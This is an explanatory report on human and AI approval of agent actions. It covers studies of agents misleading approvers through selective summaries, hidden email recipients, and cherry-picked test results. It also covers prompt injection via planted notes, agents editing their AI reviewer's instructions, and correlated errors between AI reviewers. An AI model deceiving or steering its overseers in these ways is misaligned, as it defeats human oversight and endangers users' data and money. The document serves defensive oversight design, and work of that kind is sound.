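A gate that runs exactly the approved action gives little protection if the approver misunderstood that action. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent prepares the email, adds a hidden copy to an outside address, and tells the approver that it is sending the report to the boss, which is true but omits the second recipient. If the approver consents, the gate sends the email with the hidden copy. Kodathala and colleagues gave such a description to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved. When the same models saw the recipients that the gate read from the email, all 15 refused.

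The agent did not need to forge, alter or reuse an approval. It steered the approver by supplying what the approver judged. An agent can do this through

- the summary, by leaving out a recipient or a side effect;
- the framing, by calling an unusual action routine or urgent;
- the supporting files, by attaching the test run that passed and leaving out the ones that failed;
- the choice of what to ask, by requesting approval only for a harmless-looking last step.

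None of these requires a false statement. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), discussing influence in general, points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true.

### What you see is what you sign

Electronic signatures had a similar problem before agents existed. A signature covers a string of data, but the signer sees only what a screen displays. The requirement that the two match is called "what you see is what you sign." This requirement fails when whoever controls the screen benefits from a mismatch. The usual remedy is a trusted path, in which trusted code generates the display from the data and shows it where no other program can change it. Hardware wallets, small devices that sign cryptocurrency payments, have their own screens so that an infected computer cannot misrepresent a payment.

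An agent often controls the chat or terminal where the approval request appears. Even when it doesn't, an attacker may be able to influence the wording. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, describe a class of attacks called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which an attacker pads the request with harmless text, pushes the dangerous part out of view, or gets the agent to write a misleading summary. They compare two ways to produce what the person sees:

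ordinary request = f(label on the web page, text from the model)

trustworthy request = g(the action itself, the user's instruction)

An attacker who controls a web page can influence any confirmation text taken from that page. For example, a button labelled "Save draft" might submit a transfer of 5,000 to a stranger, and a confirmation that repeats the label would ask the user whether to save a draft. The Verifiable Action Card instead reads the recipient and the amount from the form the browser is about to submit. It displays them outside the web page, warns the user if their instruction did not mention either one, and makes refusal the default.

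In a benchmark of 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68 to 100 percent of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. The browser still completed 78 percent of the legitimate tasks. A program played the user, so the result shows that the card contained enough information to refuse the attacks, but not that people would refuse them. The card recognises a recipient by the name of the form field or the format of an email address, so it may miss one that fits neither pattern.

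### Rules for a trusted card

ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, also uses trusted rendering. Its approval card follows six rules:

- The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file that the action affects. A warning marks each one that is new.
- Each value appears in quotation marks with its type, so the setting *true* and the word "true" look different.
- Invisible characters become visible markers, and a long run of blanks becomes a count. The card shortens long values, adds a warning and lets the approver expand them.
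- Names that the agent chose for arguments appear in a separate section with a fixed prefix. An argument named "Verified by client" therefore can't pass for one of the gateway's own labels.
- A warning marks any command that contains program code.
- The agent's explanation goes in a collapsed box, with a label stating that the agent wrote it and that it may be false.

If the agent claims that the user asked for the action, the card also marks that claim as unverified. In one test, making this claim was enough to let the agent write to its memory without approval. A gate should not decide whether to ask for approval based on the agent's account of who wanted the action.

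Trusted rendering also requires different actions to produce different cards, which exact binding does not guarantee. The Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, passed the earlier test of whether the approved action is the one that runs. But its form for questions to the user displays whatever text the tool's server supplies. Kodathala and colleagues produced identical requests for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another, and both went through after acceptance. The MCP specification directs sensitive questions to a different mode, so the problem affects developers who use the form for them anyway. AP2, Google's payment protocol, has a smaller gap. Its sample card shows the merchant's name, but the signed mandate depends on the merchant's identifier, so two merchants could look the same.

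Cards that differ may still look alike to a person. Two account numbers that differ only by a swapped pair of digits produce different cards, but a tired bookkeeper could easily mistake one for the other.

### Experiments with simulated approvers and language models

Kodathala and colleagues measured what the trusted card adds using the 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. In each pair, the agent requested the attacker's action but described it as the action the user wanted. The attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time when the simulated approver had only the agent's description, and 3 percent of the time when it could compare the trusted card with the user's task. The attacks that still succeeded with the card all involved actions, such as fetching a web page, that the gateway's policy allowed without approval.

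This approver never misread a card, so 3 percent is a best case. In a separate scripted test, the agent disguised a different email as the expected report. With a simulated approver who overlooks some details, the trusted card reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 10 percent, in 20 trials with each kind of screen.

The team also simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen. Against this approver, 54 percent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded with or without the trusted card. When the team removed the explanation from the card, the rate fell to 5 percent. The simulation assumes this trust, so it can't show how many people would behave this way, but it shows that labelling an explanation "untrusted" protects only approvers who act on the label. The formal proof of ASU has the same limit, because it assumes the person decides from the trusted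 fields.

Leaving fields off the card also let more attacks through, even when the agent described its actions honestly. A card that showed only the payee and the amount let through 20 percent of attacks, compared with 6 percent for the full card. An approver who sees only those two fields cannot notice a changed message or an extra recipient.

The test with language models used 15 models from nine vendors. Each model received the user's request verbatim, along with a request to approve one action. There were 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions that looked slightly suspicious. The models caught 30 percent of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98 percent when shown the trusted card. Every model did better with the card, and individual rates ranged from 13 to 52 percent with the description and from 90 to 100 percent with the card.

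The results by type of attack help explain the gain. From the description alone, no model caught a hidden recipient, a forged description or a harmful command behind a long run of blanks, because the description contained no sign of them. The models caught 96 percent of look-alike web addresses from the description, because the agent's text repeated the address. With the trusted card, their lowest catch rate was 88 percent, for cases where the agent had openly replaced a value with a plausible alternative.

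The models refused none of the harmless actions when shown the description, but 16 percent when shown the card. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The team had used placeholder text instead of real reports and messages, and only the card displayed it. Of the 103 wrongful refusals, 88 cited the placeholder, and without those the rate would have been about 2 percent. The placeholder does not explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92 percent if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss. But a card that shows more detail gives approvers more to object to, and the rate of wrongful refusals with real messages is unknown.

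Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, so these models did not behave like the simulated approver who believes the agent. The models also had a reliable copy of the user's request. Without that copy, an approver who sees two recipients cannot tell whether the user wanted both. No people took part in any of these experiments.

### Truthful displays and hidden consequences

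Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested approval screens with people in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and a trusted card would display them correctly. The action is still forbidden because the file contains the invoice rows that the agent copied several steps earlier.

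Trusted rendering makes different actions look different, but here the same action has different consequences depending on its history. If the card shows the tool, the file name and the recipient, it looks the same whether the file contains totals or individual rows, so the approver has to treat the two cases alike. A fingerprint of the file would differ between them, but the approver could not tell from it which one was harmful. Similarly, a bookkeeper who cannot read database commands learns little from seeing the exact text of one.

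Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to one of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. In two-thirds of the unsafe requests, the harm depended on earlier steps.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Safe requests approved, of 120 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16 seconds |
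| The exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23 seconds |
| The exact details, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33 seconds |

The exact details seem to have helped, but people who saw them still approved more than 40% of the unsafe requests. The log and the restrictions reduced this share further, though participants took more than twice as long as with the short description. The last screen stated the consequence in one place, for example that the attachment came from individual invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user still had to decide whether that was acceptable.

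It is uncertain whether stating the consequence was better than giving people the log. After adjustment, people shown the consequence approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. Only 20 people used each screen. Half the requests were unsafe, but unsafe requests would be much rarer in real work, which may make approvers less alert. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

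Logs can also mislead reviewers. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors in a display that listed and summarised an agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues note that it also raised participants' false confidence.

A statement of consequences is only as reliable as the program that writes it. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a recorder logs what the agent's tools actually do and never reads the agent's own account. When the agent writes a new file, the program links it to everything the agent drew on:

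sources(new file) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ … ∪ sources(input k)

This may overstate what the file contains, but it does not silently drop a sensitive source. If the record is incomplete, the program reports that the evidence is insufficient instead of declaring the action safe.

The volunteers saw consequence statements that were correct by design. In a separate test on 120 unsafe actions, the program flagged 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. Among unsafe actions that depended on earlier steps, it caught 86 percent, but only 64 percent when part of the record was missing. Nobody has tested whether people notice when such a statement is wrong. A wrong statement that sounds certain could do more harm than a long log, because it would give the approver a reason to stop checking.

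### Review anchored on the agent's explanation

A coding agent that opens a pull request usually writes the description too, so the reviewer receives the change and the argument for it together. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how this could affect review inside AI companies. The team, which includes researchers at the University of Oxford and the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, used public documents to model a typical company that lets agents write its code. One of their methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, comes from safety engineering and is used to find how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard even though no single part fails.

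Carlucci and colleagues identified a pattern called rationale-anchored review. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code forms an expectation and checks whether the code fits it, instead of working out independently what the code does. This makes the reviewer more likely to miss something the explanation left out. They argue that more time would not solve the problem, because even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's account. Automated monitoring may not correct it either, because at the companies whose documents they used, monitoring happens after the agent's session ends, so a warning may arrive after the merge.

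A second pattern, codebase saturation, develops over months. The agent's code, tests and documentation become part of the codebase, and people and agents use them to judge later changes. Suppose an agent habitually treats a missing payment date as today's date. Once several tests and a page of documentation repeat this mistake, a new change that contains it looks consistent with the rest of the program, and a correct change may look wrong. A reviewer who carefully compares each change with the existing code is then using a standard that the agent helped to write.

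Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that either pattern occurs in practice. Public documents describe how work is supposed to happen, and only the companies have the records to check how it actually happens. Neither pattern requires a hostile agent, and the method is not designed to analyse hostile agents. An agent that wanted to mislead reviewers could presumably exploit both patterns.

Controlled studies show that people miss an agent's mistakes when the work looks finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the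 code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have revealed little.

Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence of whether a participant had fixed the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although finding and fixing a defect also takes time. Visible failures seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These comparisons involve few people, so the exact rates are unreliable.

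In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic work with agents that an attacker had compromised, for example choosing a job candidate after a hidden note in a résumé had biased the agent. Only 8.6 percent noticed that something was wrong. Technical experts were often more susceptible than others, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. The participants were using the agents as assistants rather than acting as official approvers, who might do better.

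Reviewers may also overestimate their own caution. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 61 percent said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. But the paper also describes an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling a code change as AI-written had no clear effect on whether they accepted it. More complex code did make them more likely to accept an incorrect change, which is another reason an exact display may not be enough.

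None of these experiments isolates anchoring, which would require two groups to review the same changes, one with the agent's explanation and one without. The evidence supports the general concern that people rely too much on work that looks complete, but it does not show how much the explanation adds to that reliance.

Researchers have tested the effect of explanations more directly on AI reviewers, with mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work in which carefully refined pull-request descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. In another study it cites, hiding the code's comments from the model worked better than telling it to distrust them. A third study found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples.

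### Reports and tests selected by the agent

Agents also write reports on their own finished work, and a reviewer may use those reports as evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with automatic logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports referred to about one action in 11. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

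The low share of actions reported is not evidence of concealment, because a useful summary has to leave things out and many of the missing actions were probably trivial. The method also matched each statement in a report to at most one action, so a sentence about editing ten files counted as covering one edit. More worryingly, the share was about the same whether or not a person later had to correct the agent's work, so an incomplete report was no sign of trouble. The reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan, so they were least faithful in the sessions where a reviewer most needed to know what had changed.

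The study does not establish how often the reports contained false statements. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure this with a language model but dropped the result after checking 99 statements by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 that a person judged unsupported.

Even accurate evidence can be worth very little if the agent selects it. Suppose a correct change passes every test, while a faulty change passes any given test 10 percent of the time. If the reviewer chooses one test and it passes, this result is ten times as likely with a correct change as with a faulty one. Now suppose the agent runs 20 independent tests and shows the reviewer only one that passed. With a faulty change, the chance of having at least one to show is

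1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A pass is now only about 1.14 times as likely with a correct change as with an incorrect one (1 / 0.88), so it is very weak evidence that the change is correct, even though the test result is real. The numbers are invented, but selection weakens evidence this way whenever the reviewer doesn't know what the agent left out.

### Evidence from outside the agent

One remedy is to have a separate process collect the evidence. Dykstra calls this decoupled evidence, and Hossain and colleagues' recorder is an example. The process should keep every test run, including failures, so that the reviewer in the example would see about two passes in 20. The reviewer or the gate can also fix the list of tests before the agent sees any results, which leaves the agent less room to choose.

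Another approach is to show the raw evidence next to the summary. Abnormal AI's *Make Every PR Prove Itself* describes how the security company handles more than 200 agent-written pull requests a day. Each pull request from its internal coding system must include evidence, such as a screenshot of the running program, a service's response, or the log line for a processed record. A test plan goes on the pull request before the agent writes any code.

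Raw material is harder to misread than a summary, but the agent still runs the tests and collects the results. One early screenshot offered as proof showed a blank page, even though the server had reported success and the page had the right title. The screenshot tool now reports how much of the image differs from the background colour and what text is visible. In another case, two programs ignored the test settings without any error. A test can then look successful while using the wrong database, so a separate program now records which services each test environment contacted. Abnormal AI does not report how many defects this approach catches.

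The reviewer also needs a standard from outside the change. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of five functions. Claude found every textbook error, such as a loop that stops one step too early. When the reviewers had no specification, detection of bugs that required knowledge of a particular field ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In one function that used the wrong method to estimate a rate, all five reviews raised a different issue and declared the code correct. A person who didn't know the rule would have the same difficulty. A written specification lets the reviewer compare the code with what it is supposed to do. It also helps against codebase saturation, as long as the agent did not write it or a person checked it against the real requirement.

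A team can reduce anchoring by hiding the agent's explanation until the reviewer has written down what the change does. This follows from the pattern Carlucci and colleagues describe, but they did not test it. Hiding the explanation would slow the review, and an explanation can help the reviewer find the relevant part of a large change.

These remedies work only if people use the evidence. Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and made checking easy, while other security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. Linking each claim to the log entry behind it is therefore more likely to help than a general reminder to be careful. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools separate what the AI claims from what a person has verified, and show which questions remain open.

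## When the reviewer is another AI model

Agents now produce more work than people can check carefully, so many companies give part of the approver's job to a second AI model. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, though 82 percent said developers still check most or all AI-written code by hand before merging it. Only 14 percent said their organisations have clear standards for this review and apply them consistently.

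### AI reviewers in current products

In September 2026, GitHub introduced an option, now in public preview, to count approvals from Copilot, its AI reviewer. Administrators can limit the option to certain file paths, and new code cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a human reviewer's. With the option off, Copilot still posts an assessment of whether a change is ready, but the gate doesn't count it.

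OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox and needs approval for most actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode, released in April 2026, in which a separate agent gives that approval instead of the user. The paper illustrates the mode with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and the other three led to a question for the user. Cursor also has an agent that judges risky actions before they run.

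*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang and two colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic combines AI review with human approval. A second agent reviews each change before it becomes a pull request. More agents then search the pull request for bugs, and others vote on each finding. A classifier rates the risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve. Some parts of the code always need a person. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a blog post by the software developer paddo, lists billing, the automatic updater and the CI files among them.

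From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, and the share it later reversed fell by more than 40 percent. This is encouraging, but exactly twice as many merges with a 40 percent lower reversal rate would still mean 20 percent more reversals. The team also used gradual releases and other safeguards, so the figures do not isolate the AI reviewers' contribution.

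The best argument for AI review is that a model can apply the same checks to every change, however many are waiting. In Anthropic's main code repository, changes per day rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent after it introduced AI review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a model reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI. AI review is also fast, with Copilot usually taking less than 30 seconds.

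An AI reviewer that leaves more comments does not necessarily find more bugs. *Mining Developers' Feedback to CodeRabbit Reviews in the Wild* (Lin et al., 2026) studied 31,073 AI review comments that developers had answered. The developers accepted 36.4 percent and rejected 56.3 percent, often because the comment was wrong, redundant or outside the scope of the change.

A model may already do better than a tired person at approving single actions. OpenAI's reviewer refused the action in 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings. The people in Anthropic's test blocked 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The two tests used different cases, so the difference between these rates does not measure the size of the advantage.

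### Credentials and text that the author controls

An AI reviewer's independence from the agent it reviews depends on whether the reviewer runs under credentials the agent cannot use, whether it reads text the agent wrote, and whether the two make mistakes on the same cases.

Copilot reviews under its own account, which helps if the author agent can't access that account or the settings. For Codex, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that the feature changes who reviews requests to leave the sandbox but doesn't change the sandbox itself. But users can write rules that let some commands skip review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule lets an agent do almost anything without the reviewing agent seeing it.

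Anthropic's guide to AI review concludes that separation of duties holds only if the gate requires a person's approval. Like Manji, Anthropic recommends requiring approval from code owners and making every code owner a person. It also tells teams to keep the code owners' credentials away from agents.

The text that a reviewer reads is harder to control. GitHub lets a team give Copilot review instructions in repository files, and Copilot reads them from the branch under review so that people can test new instructions before merging them. An author agent can therefore change the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request that it submits for approval. This is good reason to draw an arrow from the author to the reviewer in the who-can-act-as-whom graph. A team can reduce the risk by leaving the instruction files out of the paths that Copilot may approve, so that a person has to look at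 any change to them. Copilot does not see replies to its comments, so an author cannot use them to argue against an objection.

The Claude Code team's risk classifier raises a similar problem. When it decides that a change needs no human review, it is in effect one of the approvers. If it reads the author agent's description of the change, the author can influence how many people review the change. A fixed list of files that always need human review does not depend on that description.

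Feedback also gives the agent under review some influence. When OpenAI's reviewer refuses an action, it explains why, and in more than half of cases Codex then finds an acceptable alternative. A hostile agent could use the same explanation to reword its request, so OpenAI stops a run after repeated refusals. In tests, people and other AI systems still misled the reviewer into approving some commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

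### The cost of correlated errors

Suppose neither the credentials nor the text is a problem, and two reviewers each miss a fraction p of harmful changes. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a fraction p². To allow for shared mistakes, let A be 1 when the first reviewer misses a harmful change and 0 when it catches it, and let B be the same for the second reviewer. The correlation between A and B is

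r = [Pr(both miss) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

and rearranging gives

Pr(both miss) = p² + r·p·(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives p + r(1 − p), the chance that the second reviewer misses a change that the first missed. The table shows the results when each reviewer has a 10 percent miss rate.

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
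| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.11 doubles the joint miss rate, from 1 to 2 percent. Adding more reviewers may not help much either. In a simple model, all reviewers decide alike in a fraction r of cases and independently in the rest. Then k reviewers all miss a fraction

r·p + (1 − r)·pᵏ

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this never falls below 5 percent, however many reviewers vote. Other statistical models with the same r give different results for three or more reviewers, but most voting schemes that use copies of one AI model have a similar limit.

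Reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same changes, because some bugs are harder to find. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this point about agreement between models in general and shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independent models would do. The joint miss rate is the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects the choice of remedy. A model from another company may not share the first one's blind spots, but it may still miss a bug that is hard for any reviewer to find.

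### Knight and Leveson's experiment and its successors

Engineers worried about shared mistakes long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between their outputs, in the hope that the teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programmers did not communicate. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

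Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the same specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed a 200-case entry test, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the failures occurred because the specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

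Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The worst group still failed on 419 cases, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern on 224 programming problems with twelve models. About two-thirds of the pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. Majority voting among three or five programs achieved 43 or 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30 percent. Changing the prompt made almost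 no difference, so telling copies of one model to think differently is unlikely to make their failures independent.

These experiments concern programs that agents wrote, not reviews. They are still relevant because a reviewer also has to work out what the code should do, and one that misreads the specification in the same way as the author will probably accept the author's mistake.

### Shared errors and self-preference in language models

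Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, with only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend. If it continues, better models will miss fewer bugs, but other models may also miss a larger share of those bugs.

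Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. The effect was especially strong for some models from the grader's own company.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, but these are not suitable values for r in the formula for missed bugs. Each error is the difference between a model's forecast and the same yes-or-no outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which is closer to reviewing, language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of a specialised grading model, even when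 they were allowed more reasoning.

A model may also favour its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many earlier measurements mixed this bias with quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tried to separate the two by comparing each model with a neutral judge. Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75 percent of the time, but Gemini, the neutral judge, also chose Claude's code 63 percent of the time. Much of the remaining gap reflected a preference for documented code. With differences of style removed, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own code.

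This is encouraging about favouritism but gives little evidence about shared blind spots. A model can judge its own code impartially and still miss a bug because it misunderstands the problem the same way it did when writing the code. None of these studies measures what would happen if models deliberately coordinated.

### A reviewer from another company

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared review by the same model with review by other companies' models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents and programs, then inserted 150 errors into them. One Claude review in a fresh session and one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7 percent). Two Claude reviews in fresh sessions found 64 (42.7 percent).

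The single Claude review found 56 errors, the GPT-5.4 review found 64, and 35 were in both lists. Both reviewers missed the same 65 errors. Independent reviewers with these miss rates would have had about 54 misses in common. The formula's general form, which allows two different miss rates, gives r ≈ 0.31. The second company's model was therefore useful but far from independent.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from using a different company's model. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The pair that found 85 errors was also among the best combinations in the data. Other mixed pairs found as few as 67, only slightly more than the best Claude pair. The material was in Korean, so the automatic keyword matcher may have given too little credit to the Claude reviews written in English. The same-model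 results came from earlier sessions, and Song could not check them against raw output.

The order of the two models can matter as much as the pairing. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The table shows the share of final solutions that passed the tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
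|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 18 points, but GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's by almost nine. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's failing solutions and broke 13 working ones. In this experiment, the reviewer wrote the final program and could not run tests. A reviewer that can only approve or reject would have wrongly rejected working code instead of breaking it, so the results do not show how often such a reviewer would approve a faulty change. They are a good reason to test each model as the other's reviewer before choosing one, and not to let the reviewer rewrite the work unchecked.

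*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) studied a system that refuses to run if the author and the auditor come from the same company. The test used 110 faulty programs that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading by the auditor caught 10.7 percent. Eight readings by the same model caught 30 percent and also flagged 16 percent of correct programs. If the readings had been independent, eight would have caught about 60 percent.

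Dong also tried a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the programs. When Dong counted only objections serious enough to block the change, this model caught 26 percentage points fewer of the faulty programs than the other reviewer did, but it flagged only 3.3 percent of the correct ones. When Dong counted any comment as a flag, the same-company model caught more of the faulty programs, 59 percent compared with 35 percent. Comparing two reviewers' rejection rates can therefore confuse a difference in strictness with a difference in what they notice.

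paddo's post gives a practical example. In five weeks of logs, 51 reviews by another company's model covered a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of them found a serious bug. The log is an anecdote, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs entered the code after Claude's review. Nor did anyone compare the results with a second Claude review.

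About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, and paddo had Claude check each finding and discard the false ones. This saves time, but if Claude overlooked a bug because it misunderstood the code, it may reject a correct report of that bug for the same reason. Sending serious disagreements to a person would avoid this.

### Fresh context and standard inputs

A reviewer from the same company as the agent should at least start in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same code or action both in a new conversation, where it was presented as the user's, and in a conversation where it appeared in the model's own earlier output. Models gave more favourable ratings when it appeared in their own output, and in one test they were five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions.

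The bias was greater for faulty code, which made the ratings less useful. In a new conversation, correct code received a higher rating than faulty code 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent when the model rated its code in a follow-up message and 89 percent when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself, and more reasoning did not reliably help. The bias was weaker for code from other sources, so a company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of examples may overestimate how well the reviewer will judge its own work.

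A new conversation removes this bias but leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. In Song's data, the errors that two fresh Claude reviews both found made up an average of 52 percent of all the errors either found. This overlap was 60 percent between a fresh review and one in the original conversation, and 37 to 46 percent between reviews by different models. A second pass in the original conversation also scored significantly lower than a fresh review on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms.

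The results in *Style, Not Self* suggest that a system should format all code alike and remove comments before a model reviews it. Removing comments also takes away one place where the code's author can write to the reviewer. In the display experiment with 15 models, replacing the agent's description with the exact action raised detection from 30 to 98 percent, a much larger gain than any change of reviewer in these studies.

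The reviewer's instructions also affect its verdicts. Dong's auditor flagged 69 percent of correct scientific programs when its instructions began with the whole research problem, even though each program solved only one step. When the instructions named that step as the task, the auditor flagged 36 percent of correct programs, but it also caught fewer of the faulty ones, 73 percent instead of 88.

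No reviewer can find some bugs because nobody has said what the program should do. In Dong's main experiment, the first three groups of auditors all missed 57 of the faulty programs. Two models judged that the written specification did not settle the correct result for 44 of these. This is only a judgment models made after the experiment, but it is consistent with the ambiguities Ron and colleagues found. In such cases, clarifying the specification may help more than adding a third reviewer.

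### Deterministic checks and human sampling

A deterministic check is ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input, such as a program that compares each number in a report with the file it came from. Dong tested such a check on 49 reports that disagreed with their own data and 25 whose errors were consistent throughout. The check flagged all 49 of the inconsistent reports but none of the other 25, while the AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. A consistency check cannot detect a consistent fabrication, but a model may flag the result as implausible.

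The two also complemented each other on faulty datasets. A program written from the datasets' documentation caught 92 of 140 faults, the model caught 65, and together they caught 112. Both missed the other 28; independent reviewers with the same miss rates would both have missed about 26. This gives r ≈ 0.07, compared with 0.31 for the two models in Song's experiment. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed and Dong chose which faults to insert. Still, it makes sense that a program and a language model would fail for different reasons. CI results are also this kind of evidence, as long as the author agent cannot alter the tests.

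People can then check a random sample of the changes the models approved. If a person examines n changes and finds none harmful, the harmful share of all approved changes is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, or about 1 percent for a sample of 300. If the person recognises only half of the harmful changes, that limit doubles to about 2 percent. The agent must not be able to predict which changes the person will check, and the person should judge each change before seeing the model's judgment.

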